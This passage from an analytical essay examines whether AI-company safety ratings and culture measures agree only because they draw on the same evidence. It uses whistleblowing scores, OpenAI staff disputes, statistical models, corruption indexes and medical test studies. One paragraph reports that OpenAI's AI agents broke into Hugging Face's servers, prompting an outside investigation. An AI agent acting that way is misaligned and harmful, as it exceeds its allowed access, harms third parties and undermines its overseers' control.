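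SaferAI helped write the safety framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and later scored it, as the study discloses. G42 ranked third of the 12 developers overall and third on culture, with 47%. Expert help may well have improved the framework, but a high score from SaferAI for a document it helped write is weak evidence about how people at G42 behave.

The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistleblowing policies an average of 4.7 out of 10, with full marks for protecting people who report violations of the safety framework. It commented that Meta's policy scores were reasonable but that the enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement undermined them. A culture measure that used only policies would reflect the 4.7 but not the enforcement.

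The same whistleblowing policy can count towards several scores. The AI Safety Index has one indicator for how public the policy is and another for how good it is. Reporting arrangements appear again under "Culture" in the index's safety frameworks domain. AIWI also rates companies on whether they publish the policy. In its campaign, AIWI cites the index's finding that most companies had not published theirs, while the institute behind the index credits AIWI with supporting its research on the same policies. A reader who saw both organisations' work might think they had reached the finding separately.

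### A correlation of 0.92 that proves very little

The whistleblowing scores can illustrate incorporation, in which the measure being checked is also part of the criterion. The Future of Life Institute's staff scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether employees can report anonymously, and averaged the results. Suppose a researcher uses these averages as a new measure of speak-up culture and checks them against the index's governance grades. The table gives both, with the grades converted to points on the institute's scale. The last column gives SaferAI's culture scores for comparison.

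| Company | Whistleblowing policy average | Governance grade | Grade points | SaferAI culture score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | B | 3.0 | 63% |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | C− | 1.7 | 12% |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | C | 2.0 | 15% |
| Meta | 4.7 | D+ | 1.3 | 3% |
| xAI | 1.0 | F | 0.0 | 58% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | D− | 0.7 | Not scored |
| Mistral | 0.5 | F | 0.0 | Not scored |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | F | 0.0 | Not scored |
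| Z.ai | 0.0 | F | 0.0 | Not scored |

The correlation between the policy averages and the grade points is about 0.92. Few culture measures in any industry reach a correlation that high, and a careless researcher might mistake it for strong evidence that the measure is valid.

Part of the explanation is that the policy score contributes to the grade. It is one of the four governance indicators, and reviewers read sheets showing the averages before grading. If the grade were a plain average of four uncorrelated indicators with equal variance, each would still correlate with the grade at 0.5 (one divided by the square root of four), because it makes up a quarter of the grade. In reality, the indicator for how public a policy is is based on many of the same documents as the indicator for its quality. If those two were perfectly correlated and the other assumptions still held, each would correlate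 with the grade at about 0.82, even if both were useless as measures of culture.

Missing information accounts for much of the rest. The institute gave zero points wherever it had no information. Z.ai answered the company survey but skipped the whistleblowing questions, and it scored zero on all 29 points. That score, like Palantir's zero for security, may reflect a lack of disclosure more than poor practice. Reviewers who had little to read about a company's governance were also likely to give it a low grade, so missing information lowered both the whistleblowing score and the grade.

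Replacing the 29 points with a single label tests how much they add to the correlation with governance grades. Each company gets a 1 if it published a dedicated whistleblowing policy or described one in the summer 2026 survey, and a 0 if it did neither. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta get a 1, and the other five get a 0. This label correlates with the governance grades at 0.89, almost as well as the full policy score. Among the companies that did supply information, the policy score tracks the grades less closely. Google DeepMind's average is within 0.1 of Anthropic's, but its governance grade is 1.3 points lower.

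Some of the 0.92 correlation may be real, since companies that protect whistleblowers could easily be better governed in other ways. Removing the policy score from the grade and recalculating the correlation would help test this, but outsiders can't do so because each reviewer gave one grade for the whole domain.

The result is very different for SaferAI's culture scores. Across the five companies that have both a SaferAI culture score and a governance grade, the correlation is about 0.01. Without xAI, which has a well-worded framework but got an F from the institute's reviewers, it rises to 0.98. SaferAI also scored an older version of Anthropic's framework than the one in the index. With so few companies, neither correlation is very reliable. But xAI illustrates how two measures can draw on the same type of document and still disagree if one of them also uses other evidence.

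### OpenAI's exit contracts, from event to score

The 2024 dispute at OpenAI is a useful example because it affected so many scores. Bullock and Arnold recount how news broke that May that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disclosure and non-disparagement terms. Those who refused stood to lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. The terms would have barred anyone who signed from criticising OpenAI indefinitely, even using facts that were already public.

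OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. A few weeks later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" the public about serious risks from AI. In July, according to Transformer, insiders also raised concerns that OpenAI's agreements appeared to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. OpenAI denied ever trying to prevent staff from going to regulators. In October it became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy.

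OpenAI's Reporting Culture entry includes the resignations and the contract dispute, which could lower its governance grade and its overall grade. Any culture measure that an outsider builds from departures and news reports would include the same events, probably from the same articles. The open letter appears only in OpenAI's entry, perhaps because a scandal at OpenAI prompted it. Google DeepMind employees signed it too, so a complaint by staff at both companies counts only against OpenAI.

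The dispute also improved some of OpenAI's scores. The policy OpenAI published afterwards, in a version updated in January 2026, averaged 5.4 out of 10 on policy quality, the third-highest average. AIWI's page, which predates Anthropic's publication of its own policy, credits only OpenAI, out of six companies, with a public whistleblowing policy. OpenAI might not have published it without the dispute. AIWI lists OpenAI with Volkswagen and Apple among companies that published their policies only after trouble, and warns that publishing a policy doesn't guarantee that people can safely use it.

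Transformer questioned how much of the new policy was public relations. It pointed out that reports go through OpenAI's legal team, which would also defend the company if a report led to a dispute. But companies sometimes learn from embarrassment, and OpenAI staff may be better protected than they were in early 2024. Raters who have only the press coverage and the policy can't tell how much has changed inside the company.

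### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI's latest dispute is harder to score because the two sides disagree about what happened. By October 1, 2026, the company had confirmed parting ways with three employees. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports OpenAI's statement that its investigation had confirmed that they handled sensitive information outside company procedures, broke its policies and damaged trust.

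The three were the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They gave their account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) covered the letter on October 9. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate how OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain in detail what the three had done.

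The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its summer edition four months before the dismissals, so they did not affect those grades. If the next edition includes them, they could fit at least four of the six types of evidence for reporting culture. Reviewers could treat them as a whistleblowing case, a signal from leadership about dissent, a leak of safety information and a set of departures linked to safety, and so might mistake one event for a pattern.

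A culture measure compiled from news reports would also include the dismissals. Its scorers would have to choose between the same two accounts, without access to OpenAI's investigation or the messages Korbak sent to METR. CBS News reported in its headline that OpenAI parted ways with researchers who the company says mishandled information, while ABC News reported in its headline that OpenAI fired safety researchers in a dispute over AI risks. If the scorers for both the safety rating and the culture measure rely on ABC News' version, and OpenAI's account is the accurate one, they will probably mark the company down for the same mistaken reason.

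Culture also depends on how the dismissals affected the remaining staff, not just on why they happened. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking freely. That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds to fire them, because remaining staff may not know or believe the official reason. Colleagues who know the details might instead think the company was right and keep raising concerns as before. Staff could say which of these has happened, but it can't be determined from news reports about the firings.

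SaferAI bases its culture score for OpenAI on the wording of the company's framework, so firing three safety researchers, whether for leaking secrets or for doing their jobs, would leave the score at 15%.

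## How can two measures agree when neither tracks culture?

A new culture measure could rank the nine companies in the AI Safety Index in almost the same order as the index does, even if neither ranking has much to do with how people at those companies handle risk. This can happen in at least four ways: incorporation, criterion contamination, common error and feedback. It is useful to distinguish them because a precaution against one may not prevent the others.

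### Four routes to agreement

Some of the 0.92 correlation between the whistleblowing policy scores and the governance grades comes from incorporation, in which the measure is also part of the criterion. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, warn that incorporation makes medical tests look more accurate than they are, especially when the criterion is a judgement that a doctor used the test to reach.

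In criterion contamination, the measure influences the people who set the criterion without being part of it. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching text from a society of organisational psychologists, gives the example of a supervisor who rates an employee's decision-making after learning that the employee got a top score on a reasoning test. The rating may then reflect the test score as much as the employee's decisions. A researcher who checked SaferAI's scores against the summer 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index could have had a similar problem, since the index's evidence most likely included some of those scores. Reviewers could also be influenced without seeing a score, for example if they read the culture researcher's notes on OpenAI before grading the company.

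SIOP also gives a wider definition, adapted from a 1950 paper by Brogden and Taylor, under which any irrelevant element in the criterion is contamination. This would include a supervisor's liking for an employee or a reviewer's liking for a company. The narrower definition is more useful here because it describes a problem that researchers can prevent by keeping the culture scores and notes from the reviewers.

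Two raters can make the same errors without any contact between them. Pavlou and colleagues explain that when a test is judged against a faulty criterion, the effect depends on whether the criterion tends to be wrong about the same patients, and in the same direction, as the test. If it does, their shared mistakes are counted as correct results.

Feedback from one measure to the other takes longer. The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades in July, newspapers report them, and by winter many people in the field have the impression that Anthropic leads on safety. Someone who scores Anthropic's culture the following spring may be influenced by the grades without ever having read the index. If the institute's reviewers made a mistake in July, that mistake is now part of the company's reputation and can affect later ratings.

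Economists study a related process called an information cascade, which *When experts disagree* (Coady, 2007) uses to discuss when independent opinions matter. Suppose two raters independently decide that a company is careless. A third has evidence that it is careful, but sees the two verdicts, concludes that two pieces of evidence probably outweigh one, and goes along with them. The fourth and fifth reason the same way. The five matching verdicts are then based on only two pieces of evidence. If each piece has a 30% chance of being wrong, there is a 9% chance that both are wrong, and so are all five raters.

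Researchers can deal with incorporation by removing the shared part from the criterion, if the rater publishes enough detail. They can reduce feedback by scoring culture only from material that predates the rating. Neither precaution helps much against common error, and keeping the raters apart doesn't either.

### A model with two possible worlds

A small model shows how common error can produce a high correlation. Let T be a company's true safety culture. Let S be the part of its public picture that is unrelated to its culture, such as a flattering magazine profile or a scandal in another division. A safety rating R and a culture measure C are then:

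R = aT + bS + e

C = cT + dS + f

The numbers a and c measure how strongly each score is linked to the true culture, and b and d measure how strongly each is linked to the irrelevant part of the public picture. The terms e and f are leftover noise, such as one reviewer's quirks. T, S, e and f are independent of each other. R, C, T and S are standardised, so each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 across companies.

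For standardised scores, the correlation is simply the average of R × C. Multiplying out the two equations gives acT² + bdS², plus terms such as adTS and bSf. Each of those extra terms multiplies two unrelated quantities, so it averages zero. T² and S² both average 1, which leaves:

corr(R, C) = ac + bd

The first part, ac, comes from culture, and the second, bd, comes from shared evidence that is irrelevant to culture. The same calculation gives a correlation of a between the rating and true culture, so a is the rating's validity. Likewise, c is the culture measure's validity. A researcher wants to know a and c but can observe only the sum ac + bd.

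The table compares two worlds. In one, both scores mostly reflect irrelevant parts of the public picture. In the other, both track culture closely.

| | Misleading world | Accurate world |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of each score (a and c) | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Link to irrelevant evidence (b and d) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Correlation due to culture (ac) | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Correlation due to irrelevant evidence (bd) | 0.64 | 0 |
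| Total correlation | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Chance that the higher-rated of two companies has the better culture | 60% | 82% |

(The last row assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. Tossing a coin would give 50%.)

The correlation is marginally higher in the world where the scores are nearly useless. Nine companies are too few to detect that difference, because the 95% confidence interval around either correlation would run from about 0.1 to above 0.9. Even a correlation known to be exactly 0.73 wouldn't show how well the scores track culture, because two equally valid scores could produce it with any validity from 0 to 0.85.

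A good measure can also fail the check in this model. Suppose someone in the misleading world runs a confidential staff survey with a validity of 0.85 and no link to the irrelevant evidence. Its correlation with the safety rating would be only 0.3 × 0.85, or about 0.26, while the culture measure with a validity of 0.30 has a correlation of 0.73. A researcher who kept whichever measure agreed better with the rating would discard the survey.

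Shared evidence can also lower a correlation if it affects the two scores in opposite directions. Public criticism by staff might lower a safety rating as a sign of trouble but raise a culture score as a sign that people feel free to speak. If both scores have a validity of 0.7, and irrelevant variation in the amount of criticism has a weight of 0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other, they correlate at only 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24, even though both are fairly good measures.

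The other routes break the model's assumption that e and f are unrelated. With incorporation, the rating includes the culture measure's noise, so even random mistakes produce agreement. Contamination and feedback pass one score's mistakes to the other. Suppose the people scoring culture rely only on the published safety rating, so that C = 0.6R + f. Their measure would correlate with the rating at 0.6, but in the misleading world it would correlate with true culture at 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

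### How large is the shared part likely to be?

Nobody seems to have measured b and d for AI companies, but organisational researchers have estimated something similar for social science measures. Doty and Glick analysed every study published in six journals over 12 years that measured several traits by several methods and reported all the correlations. They attributed 46% of the variation in the measures to the traits and 32% to shared methods.

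In the model, those percentages correspond to a and c of about 0.68 and b and d of about 0.57. Two such measures with a shared method would correlate at 0.78, with 0.32 of that coming from the method. In the misleading world, irrelevant evidence accounts for 64% of the variation, twice the average of 32%. That world is still useful as a warning, because an average gives little information about the worst cases.

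Campbell and Fiske reprint an example from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. The children's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but their courtesy ratings correlated at only .13 with a word-association test also meant to measure courtesy. Ratings of two different traits therefore agreed far more closely than two measures of the same trait. The word-association test was very inconsistent, which explains part of the gap, but the children probably also based both ratings on general impressions of their classmates.

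It isn't always obvious what should count as T and what as S. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the boundary between a trait and a method is often ambiguous. For example, a secretive AI company deserves a lower culture score if openness is part of safety culture, but the lower score is an error if openness is separate. People who disagree about whether openness belongs could look at the same correlation and disagree about how much of it is real.

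More elaborate statistics probably won't rescue a study of nine companies. According to Marsh and colleagues, the model that best matches Campbell and Fiske's ideas often fails to give usable estimates, even with artificial data designed to suit it. A study with one rating and one culture measure also provides only one correlation for estimating four unknown numbers.

### How many independent ratings are four ratings worth?

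Collecting more ratings may not solve the problem. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that a set of sources with related errors provides only as much information as some smaller number of independent sources, and that the upper limit on that number tends to be "remarkably low".

For n equally accurate sources, the equivalent number of independent sources, also called the effective number, is:

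n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here r is the correlation between the errors of any two sources. Averaging n independent sources reduces the error variance (the square of the typical error) to 1/n of a single source's. When the errors are correlated, the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)r times as large. The formula divides n by this factor to give the number of independent sources that would leave the same amount of error.

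Four ratings with an error correlation of 0.7 are therefore worth 4 / 3.1, or about 1.3 independent ratings. The table gives other cases.

| Correlation between errors | Two ratings | Four ratings | Ten ratings | Unlimited ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 10.0 | No limit |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

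In the earlier example, the seven reviewers' personal errors were as large as the error from their shared file, so their errors had a correlation of 0.5. By the formula, they are equivalent to 1.75 independent reviewers.

The r in this formula is the correlation between the ratings' errors, though it is easy to use the correlation between the ratings by mistake. In the accurate world, the ratings correlate highly because they are all accurate. Their errors are unrelated, so four ratings count as four independent ratings. In the misleading world, the ratings correlate at almost the same level, but their errors correlate at 0.70, so four ratings count as only 1.3. Averaging four ratings would raise their validity from 0.85 to 0.96 in the accurate world, but only from 0.30 to 0.34 in the misleading one.

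*How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991) examines how much one additional expert contributes. In the example with an error correlation of 0.7, a fifth rating of the same kind would raise the effective number of independent ratings from 1.29 to 1.32. A fifth source that was just as accurate but had unrelated errors would raise it to 2.29 if the researcher gave it enough weight, so such a source is worth much more effort to get.

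### How much should agreement change someone's mind?

Bayes' rule is a way to update a belief by comparing how likely new evidence would be if the belief were true with how likely it would be if the belief were false.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that a rating and a culture measure are both valid. The alternative is that neither is valid and they only share inputs. If they are valid, there is a 90% chance that they will agree. If they only share inputs, there is still an 80% chance, because both would repeat the same news. After seeing them agree, the researcher should believe they are valid with a probability of

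(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 53%.

Now suppose the two measures share so little evidence that they would agree only 20% of the time if they were invalid. The same agreement would then raise the researcher's belief from 50% to 82%.

Disagreement would be more informative than agreement in the first case. The chance of disagreement is 10% if the measures are valid and 20% if they only share inputs, so disagreement would lower the researcher's belief that the measures are valid from 50% to 33%. xAI's conflicting scores from SaferAI and the AI Safety Index therefore deserve attention, because they suggest that at least one score is wrong or that the two scores measure different things.

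Philosophers have studied the same problem with experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers may be reliable, since they are right whenever the guru is, but a hundred of them provide no more reason to believe the guru than one does, and one provides no more than the guru alone.

A second expert's opinion can add nothing even if that expert doesn't always follow the first. Suppose the second expert agrees with the first 80% of the time, whether or not the first is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Bayes' rule compares the chance of agreement when the first expert is right with the chance when the first is wrong. Both are 80%, so they cancel out and the agreement adds no evidence. It adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right.

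We can therefore ask of any culture measure whether its scorers would be less likely to agree with a company's safety rating if that rating were wrong. Scorers who read the same articles and policies as the raters would probably be only slightly less likely to agree. Scorers who interviewed engineers at the company might well notice the mistake. A researcher could also start from the raters' evidence and check it, for example by asking former employees why they left. Goldman accepts this sort of partial independence, so a measure can still have value even if its scorers have read the AI Safety Index.

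Goldman argued that people in the same field are very often influenced by a common third expert, even if they never influence each other. He was replying to the philosopher John Pollock, who had suggested something like presuming that experts are independent until someone shows that they copied. Goldman's doubt seems right for AI safety ratings, because few people produce them and the AI Safety Index takes a lot of evidence from SaferAI.

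Coady objects that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. One exception is a follower who compares ten gurus before picking one, because that choice provides some evidence about the guru. Likewise, if a culture researcher checked several raters' evidence against inside information and then chose SaferAI's, the choice would count slightly in SaferAI's favour. Choosing it because it was free and easy to download would add no evidence.

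### Can repeated evidence ever be better?

Scientists generally prefer varied evidence to more of the same, a preference philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis. But in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, Bovens and Hartmann found that two matching reports from one instrument can sometimes confirm a hypothesis more strongly than matching reports from two independent instruments. If that result applied to AI companies, agreement between scores with shared inputs might be stronger evidence than the circularity argument suggests.

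They explain this by assuming that an unreliable instrument gives random answers, which would probably contradict each other sooner or later. An instrument that gives the same answer twice is therefore less likely to be unreliable, so both of its reports become more believable.

Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replies that scientists usually worry about systematic bias instead. In 2011, the physics group OPERA announced that it had measured particles that seemed to travel faster than light. Repeating the experiment with the same equipment could not have ruled out a hidden fault, because the fault would have produced the same wrong answer. A second group, ICARUS, used the same particle beam but a different detector, so it could catch a fault in OPERA's. A fault in OPERA's equipment became the official explanation.

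An example with a company shows how much the choice between these assumptions matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that its culture is good. A source has only a 20% chance of being reliable, in which case it always gives the right answer. If it is unreliable, it has a 20% chance of giving a favourable report, whatever the truth. One favourable report raises the chance of a good culture to 69%. A second favourable report then has one of three effects:

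- If it comes from an independent source, the chance rises to 84%.
- If it comes from the same source, and unreliable sources answer at random, the chance rises to 88%.
- If it comes from the same source, and unreliable sources are always biased in the same direction, the chance stays at 69%.

Both kinds of error occur in safety ratings. A tired coder who scores a policy almost at random is like Bovens and Hartmann's instrument, and agreement with a second coder is good evidence that this didn't happen. But a misleading article is just as misleading when it is read again. Claveau's assumption therefore fits better when the worry is that the public record is misleading, and under that assumption the second report adds no evidence.

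Claveau also considers partly independent sources and finds that more independence doesn't always help, though in that model the exceptions occur only when a source has less than an 18% chance of being reliable. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier find further exceptions, some with sources that are probably reliable, and conclude that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb". In their model, two sources with fully independent reliability still always give stronger support than two with fully shared reliability. The exceptions arise when they vary which consequence of the hypothesis each source tests.

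Two scores can cover different topics and still share the same faults. If a rating of a company's risk assessments and a measure of whether its staff speak up both rely on the same company documents, an untrue statement in those documents can make both inaccurate, even though they look like varied evidence.

### What if the public record is accurate?

A defender of the ratings could reply that this argument holds only if the public record is misleading, and the record may be accurate. If it is, a rating and a culture measure that both follow it will agree because both are correct. Sharing a source doesn't make either score less valid.

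The reply is correct, and the model allows for it. S contains only the part of the public picture that is unrelated to culture, so an accurate news story about managers who ignore warnings belongs to T, even if both raters read it in the same newspaper. In the accurate world, everybody could therefore be relying on the same excellent record.

But the correlation would be the same if the public record were a poor guide to culture. Suppose both scores are based on the whole public picture, P, so that R = 0.85P + e and C = 0.85P + f. They correlate at 0.85², or 0.72, however well P matches the true culture. If P matches it perfectly, each score has a validity of 0.85. If P correlates with it at only 0.35, each score has a validity of about 0.30, almost exactly as in the misleading world. The same raters could work equally carefully in both worlds.

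Agreement between the rating and the culture measure is evidence that both sets of scorers read the public record in much the same way. The two scores together count as only one reading of that record, and their agreement doesn't show whether the record is accurate.

A researcher may have good reasons to trust the record, such as having confirmed several news stories with people who were there. Those reasons should count, but the researcher has them before computing any correlation. Suppose they justify 70% confidence that both scores are valid. With the earlier figures of 90% and 80%, seeing the scores agree would raise that confidence to 72%.

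## How have other fields dealt with measures that share sources?

Researchers in several other fields have tried to work out whether their measures agree because they are accurate or because they share evidence. The closest parallel is the measurement of corruption, where outside experts rate countries on behaviour that officials try to hide.

### Corruption ratings that follow one another

Bribes leave few records, so corruption researchers rely mostly on expert ratings of countries and surveys of people who may have had to pay a bribe, such as company managers. Two well-known indexes combine many of these ratings and surveys. One is the Corruption Perceptions Index, published by the campaign group Transparency International. The other is the World Bank's Control of Corruption index, one of its six Worldwide Governance Indicators.

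Combining sources reduces error if their errors are independent. Knack (2006), in *Measuring Corruption in Eastern Europe and Central Asia*, argued that for many corruption ratings they are not. Experts often consult each other's ratings, and some adjust their own when they are out of line. Transparency International's *The Methodology of the TI Corruption Perceptions Index 2006* (2006) describes country experts cross-checking their conclusions in discussions with peers. Ratings by the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research firm, matched the previous results of a World Economic Forum survey but not the current ones, as they would if the firm's analysts had looked up the latest figures published at the time. Knack adds that experts can make the same mistakes without seeing each other's ratings if they read the same publications.

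The number of sources can therefore be misleading. Iceland's 2002 score in Transparency International's index came from six sources, but these were just two surveys of executives, each counted for three different years. In such a small country, many of the same people probably answered both surveys.

Knack's most striking evidence concerns the International Country Risk Guide, a rating service for investors. In October 2001 it changed its corruption rating for one country, Switzerland, by half a point. In November it changed its ratings for more than 50 countries, most of them downwards. The correlation between its corruption ratings and Transparency International's 2001 index, published that June, rose from .72 to .91. The guide's staff probably adjusted their ratings to match the index, though they may have come closer to it by chance after a thorough review of their own. They didn't respond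 to Knack's repeated requests for an explanation.

Copying does extra damage when an index gives more weight to sources that correlate highly with the others, as the World Bank's index did. This is sensible if the sources' errors are unrelated, because accurate sources will tend to agree. But if experts share errors, an independent source disagrees with the rest and loses weight. One such source was a survey that asked firms in Eastern Europe and Central Asia how much firms like theirs paid in bribes, as a share of sales. The index gave *Nations in Transit*, an expert rating that covered mostly the same countries, 24 times as much weight as the survey.

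Under this system, adding another expert rating can make the index less accurate, because the survey then gets even less weight. Knack suggested giving equal weight to each type of source instead, so that ten experts who read the same reports would have no more influence than one. For example, firm surveys, household surveys and two kinds of expert rating could each get a quarter of the weight.

### The World Bank's reply

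Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi (2007), who created the index, rejected this criticism in *Worldwide Governance Indicators Project*. They considered 11 criticisms from four papers and dismissed them all as conceptually wrong or unsupported by evidence. On shared sources, they replied that ratings based on similar reports may agree simply because they are accurate. That is true, including for AI safety ratings, but it doesn't show whether accuracy or the shared sources explain the agreement.

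They had also devised a test in 2006, which *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Kaufmann and Kraay, 2024) updated. They reasoned that commercial experts might copy each other but were less likely to share errors with surveys of firms, so the correlation between experts and surveys could serve as a benchmark. If experts agreed with each other much more than with the surveys, shared errors might be the reason. If experts were also copying each other to smooth out differences, their agreement should grow over time.

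Kaufmann and Kraay compared four commercial rating firms with two surveys of executives for every year since 2005. On five of the six governance measures, the firms agreed with each other no more than they agreed with the surveys. The firms' agreement with each other also did not grow over time. Kaufmann and Kraay call this evidence "suggestive, not conclusive".

The test depends on the surveys being independent, and Knack had already questioned whether these two were. Both surveys favour executives with international experience, who are more likely to know the published ratings. The World Economic Forum also asks them to compare their country with a world standard, so some may look up other rankings before they answer. The two surveys also shared at least one local partner in 12 of the 51 countries that both covered.

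If executives and experts read the same reports, the test can miss the problem. Suppose every expert rating and every survey has a validity of 0.6, and irrelevant public evidence also has a weight of 0.6 in each. Any two of them will correlate at 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72, whether they are two expert ratings or a rating and a survey. The test would show no difference, even though half the correlation came from shared errors.

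Surveys of other people provide a better benchmark. *Growth and Governance* (Kaufmann, Kraay and Mastruzzi 2006), an earlier reply to different critics, compared the World Economic Forum's executive survey with other sources on government effectiveness. The Forum's survey correlated at 0.74 with the other executive survey, but at only 0.43 with the survey of firms that Knack had defended. One would expect this gap if the executives shared outside information, although the firm survey covers a single region and may have asked about somewhat different things.

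The executives' answers also correlated at about 0.7 with Afrobarometer, a survey of ordinary people, across 23 African countries. Shared reading is a weaker explanation for this correlation, because most people probably don't consult international governance ratings. The comparison between these two groups, who had learned about their governments in different ways, is some of the best evidence in the World Bank's favour.

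Kaufmann and Kraay also recalculated the indexes with equal weights for every source. The results for 2023 correlated with the originals at 0.97 or more, which they took as a sign that shared errors were not a major concern. But 24 of the 35 sources were expert assessments, so expert assessments would still dominate under equal weights. Knack had proposed a different test, which gave equal weight to each type of source.

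The two sides have moved somewhat closer in practice. By 2024 the World Bank's indicators excluded expert assessments that were explicitly based on other sources. In *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025) began screening sources more strictly. They also continued not to combine the six measures into one score, partly because many sources contribute to several measures and the correlations between the measures partly reflect those shared sources.

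Agreement on details can be more convincing than agreement on an overall score. Knack found that the firm survey and the World Economic Forum's survey both showed progress between 2002 and 2005 on bribes for licences, taxes and utilities, but little or none on public contracts and courts. A generally improving reputation would have improved the results in all of these areas. Executives could still have read about the specific reforms, but they would have needed much more detailed shared information to produce this pattern.

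### When success improves a reputation

In February 2005, *Fortune* ranked Dell first among the world's most admired companies. *Misunderstanding the Nature of Company Performance* (Rosenzweig, 2007) recounts that by early 2007, after results slumped, Dell's founder had removed the chief executive and observers were blaming complacency and hubris, which are judgements about culture. Dell's culture may have deteriorated in two years, but it is at least as likely that observers inferred a bad culture from the poor results.

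Brown and Perry (1994), in *Removing the Financial Performance Halo from Fortune's Most Admired Companies*, showed that earlier financial results heavily influenced *Fortune*'s ratings of large American companies. They argued that researchers should remove this influence before using the ratings to measure anything else, and offered a method.

A common way to remove a halo is to predict each company's rating from its financial results and subtract that prediction from the actual rating. A company that people admire more than predicted gets a positive score. Whether this helps depends on how closely profits are related to what the researcher wants to measure.

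Suppose a reputation rating correlates at 0.5 with good management and at 0.7 with profits. If profits are uncorrelated with good management, removing their influence from the rating raises its correlation with good management to 0.70. But if profits and good management correlate at 0.4, the same adjustment lowers it to 0.31, because it removes evidence of good management along with the halo effect of profits. Similarly, adjusting an AI company's culture score for bad press would make the score more accurate if the press were mistaken, but less accurate if journalists had found real problems.

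Kaufmann and colleagues also faced a halo objection from Kurtz and Schrank, who argued that experts rated governments more favourably when the economy had recently grown. When Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the analysis for all six measures and seven different years, faster growth went with significantly better ratings in 32 of 42 cases. They then treated national income in a more standard way and used a measure of education that let them include about 150 countries instead of 100. After these changes, only 6 of the 42 results still supported the objection, and in 7 faster growth went with significantly worse ratings.

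Even in the original analysis, recent growth accounted for at most 5.6% of the variation in ratings of government effectiveness. Halo effects can evidently be large in one set of ratings and small in another, and estimates of their size can depend on choices that seem minor.

University rankings also have a feedback problem. *U.S. News & World Report* asks senior university officials to rate other universities and counts those ratings towards its rankings. After accounting for earlier peer ratings and for changes in the universities' quality and performance, Bastedo and Bowman found in 2010 that the published rankings still affected later peer ratings. An official who knows little about a distant university may reasonably consult its rank before rating it, but that rating then helps determine the next ranking.

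### Why disagreement doesn't prove independence

Ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct have the opposite problem, which is that they agree too little. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major raters and found an average correlation of only 0.54. Even raters that disagree this much may not be independent.

Berg and colleagues traced 56% of the disagreement to differences in how raters measured the same topic, 38% to differences in which topics they included, and 6% to differences in the weights they gave those topics. They also found signs of a halo effect.

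The results for scope show why disagreement between raters doesn't prove that they are independent. If one rater scored pollution and another scored workplace injuries from the same company report, their scores might be unrelated, but a falsified report would mislead both. Their disagreement also wouldn't prove that either rater made a mistake, since a company can pollute very little and still have many workplace injuries.

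xAI's conflicting scores from SaferAI and the AI Safety Index don't prove independence either, because both sets of scorers used the company's published framework.

### What medicine learned about circular tests

Medical researchers usually judge a new test against a reference standard, the best available way of deciding who has the disease. No perfect standard exists for newborn sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, because blood cultures can miss infections and the symptoms resemble those of other conditions. Doctors therefore often combine several signs, which may include another blood test.

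*Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* (Chiesa, Pacifico and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies of procalcitonin, a substance in the blood that rises during infection. The studies covered 6,547 babies, 680 of whom had sepsis in the first three days of life. Many studies compared procalcitonin with an older test, such as C-reactive protein. In 10 of the 18, the older test was also part of the reference standard for diagnosing sepsis.

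This makes the older test look more accurate than it is. Suppose that 100 babies have sepsis and 100 don't, and that CRP correctly classifies 70 babies in each group. Doctors diagnose sepsis if CRP is high or a blood culture is positive. The culture detects half of the infected babies, whether their CRP is high or low, and gives no false positives.

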